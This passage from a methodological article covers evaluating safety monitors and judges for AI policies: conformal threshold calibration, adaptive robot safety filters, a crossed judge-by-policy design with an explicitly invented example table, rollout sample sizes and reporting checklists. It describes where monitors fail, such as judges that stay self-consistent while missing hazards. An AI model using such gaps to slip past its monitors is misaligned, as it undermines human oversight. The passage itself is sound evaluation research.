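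They tested both versions on maths solutions by one model that solved 90% of the problems and another that solved 26%. False alarms stayed within the limit for both. But a limit on false alarms does not ensure that the monitor catches anything. At a limit of about 30%, monitors caught over 90% of the weaker model's wrong solutions when the score came from a process reward model, but only about half when it came from the model's own confidence in its words. A separate version of the method limits missed failures.

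The guarantee assumes that calibration runs and later runs come from the same distribution, which in practice means the same policy on the same kinds of task. Suppose a safe run's score has a 0.5% chance of falling below the threshold at each step. The false-alarm rate is then 4.9% for 10-step runs and 18% for 40-step runs, so a new policy that is equally safe but takes longer would exceed the false-alarm limit. The guarantee is also on-policy, so it doesn't show whether a better policy could have rescued a flagged run.

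*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) adapts the filter's threshold during deployment, because successive states of a robot's run are not interchangeable samples. When the safety value turns out lower than the filter allowed for, the filter becomes more cautious, and over a long run the share of such errors approaches a chosen level. However, the filter checks each prediction against the judge's own value one step later, so a judge that is consistently wrong about a hazard could make few errors by this measure while the robot keeps hitting that hazard. The guarantee covers the judge's consistency with itself, not the true failure rate, although in the paper's simulations the adaptive threshold also led to fewer safety violations than a fixed one.

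### A crossed design

An evaluator who tests one judge on one policy can't tell whether an error is typical of the judge, of the policy or of that pairing. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) makes a similar point about reliability statistics: with one judge and one prompt, the data contain no variation that belongs to the judge alone. A crossed design supplies that variation by testing every judge on every policy:

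1. Choose a set of start states and use it for every policy.
2. Run each policy several times from each state, with all alarms disconnected, and record the failures.
3. Have every judge estimate the risk for every combination of policy and state.
4. Add an oracle label for each state where a solver or expert can supply one.

While the alarms are disconnected, the judge doesn't affect the outcomes, so evaluators can grade any number of judges on the same rollouts. Each state needs only one oracle label.

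#### Reading the results

The table gives invented averages over the shared states for two judges, D and E. Both judges see each state and the policy's planned next action.

| | Cautious policy | Fast policy |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in rollouts | 10% | 30% |
| Judge D's estimate | 12% | 20% |
| Judge E's estimate | 14% | 34% |
| Judge D's error | +2 points | −10 points |
| Judge E's error | +4 points | +4 points |

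The policy effect comes from the rollouts alone, where the fast policy fails 20 points more often. The judge effect is each judge's average error across the policies, −4 points for D and +4 for E. The interaction is the difference between the two judges in how much their error changes from one policy to the other. D's error changes by 12 points, while E's stays the same.

The interaction matters most for deployment. A developer can correct E by subtracting 4 points, and the correction will probably hold for a similar policy. No single correction works for D, which understates the danger of the more dangerous policy, so a developer who used D to choose between policies would see a difference of only 8 points. The evaluator should also repeat the comparison for each type of state and with squared errors.

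D's estimates differ by 8 points and E's by 20, so we can see the 12-point interaction without rollouts, but we need the rollouts to know that E is right.

If the safest policy would fail 5% of the time, the policy gap is 5 points for the cautious policy and 25 for the fast one. As on the wet ramp, the judges' ranking on the fast policy reverses when they are scored against the oracle reference, with E's error at 29 points and D's at 15. If no oracle label is available, the failure rate of any policy in the design is still an upper limit on F*.

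Connecting the alarms requires new rollouts for each pair of judge and policy, and the evaluator can then include a perfect judge for comparison.

#### How many rollouts

To estimate a failure probability F within a margin of w, with 95% confidence, a cell needs about

3.84 × F(1 − F) / w²

rollouts. If F is around 20%, that is 62 rollouts for ±10 points and 246 for ±5. With three policies and 200 states, the tighter margin would take nearly 150,000 rollouts. Averages are much cheaper. Two rollouts from each of the 200 states give a policy's average over those states within about 4 points. If the claim is about similar states in general, the margin can be as wide as 5.5 points, and then new states reduce it more than extra rollouts from the old ones.

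Sensitivity takes the most runs to measure when a policy is safe, because only failures can be used to estimate it. Measuring a sensitivity of 80% to within 10 percentage points takes 62 failures. A policy that fails in 5% of runs needs about 1,240 runs to produce that many.

#### Which parts have been tried

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, ran the largest of these crossed experiments. It covered 42 systems (14 language models, each with three prompts), nine judges and four sets of test questions, with three repeats of every judgment. Anand found that asking more questions cannot remove the interaction between judge and system. With one judge and unlimited questions, the reliability of the scores can't exceed

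system variance / (system variance + interaction variance)

On the MT-Bench benchmark, this ceiling was 0.80 with six current judges and 0.60 with all nine, including a deliberately weak one. It rose to about 0.99 when judges compared two answers instead of scoring one, but an answer then won 8.6 percentage points more often if it came first. Anand measured disagreement between judges without an independent record of which answers were good, so an error shared by all the judges would not appear in the results.

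Other studies supply the missing parts. Khullar and colleagues had several models rate one another's software patches and used the projects' own tests as the outcomes. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (Li, Shung and Stadie, 2026) gave a model the same question with different sets of evidence and sampled repeated answers for each set, which yields the model's success rate in every state. The RoboRecover benchmark started several robot policies from the same states, and Pandya and colleagues graded one monitor against both references. None of these studies combined several judges, several policies, shared states, repeated outcomes and oracle labels in one experiment, so the full design is a synthesis of their methods rather than an established protocol.

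#### What a report should state

The list below combines some of Fiedler's and Anand's recommendations for reporting language-model judges with items that the two references and the crossed design require.

- The judge's exact version, prompt and alarm threshold, and what it can see of the policy.
- The policy's version, any fallback policy, and whether the alarms were connected.
- The source of the correct answers: the policy's own outcomes, a solver, another policy or an expert's opinion.
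- How the evaluator chose the start states, and which ones are related. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues with ten tasks from each of 40 software projects, treating the tasks as independent produced false differences between equally good systems 19% of the time, compared with 3.5% when the analysis grouped tasks by project.
- The number of rollouts per cell and the time limit, and whether repeated calls were really new. In Anand's experiment, 99.8% of repeats at first returned a stored copy of the earlier answer, which would have made the judges look perfectly consistent.
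- The raw alarm rate and the corrected failure rate, with the method, the number of labels and how the evaluator chose them.
- Sensitivity and specificity for each policy separately, with intervals, and by type of failure where there are enough cases.
- The judge-by-policy interaction, and whether the conclusions are about these particular judges or about judges in general.

Current practice falls well short of this. Anand audited papers that use a language-model judge to compare systems and found that 91% named the judge, but only 39% gave its version, 46% reported any uncertainty and 20% stated whether they had repeated the evaluation.
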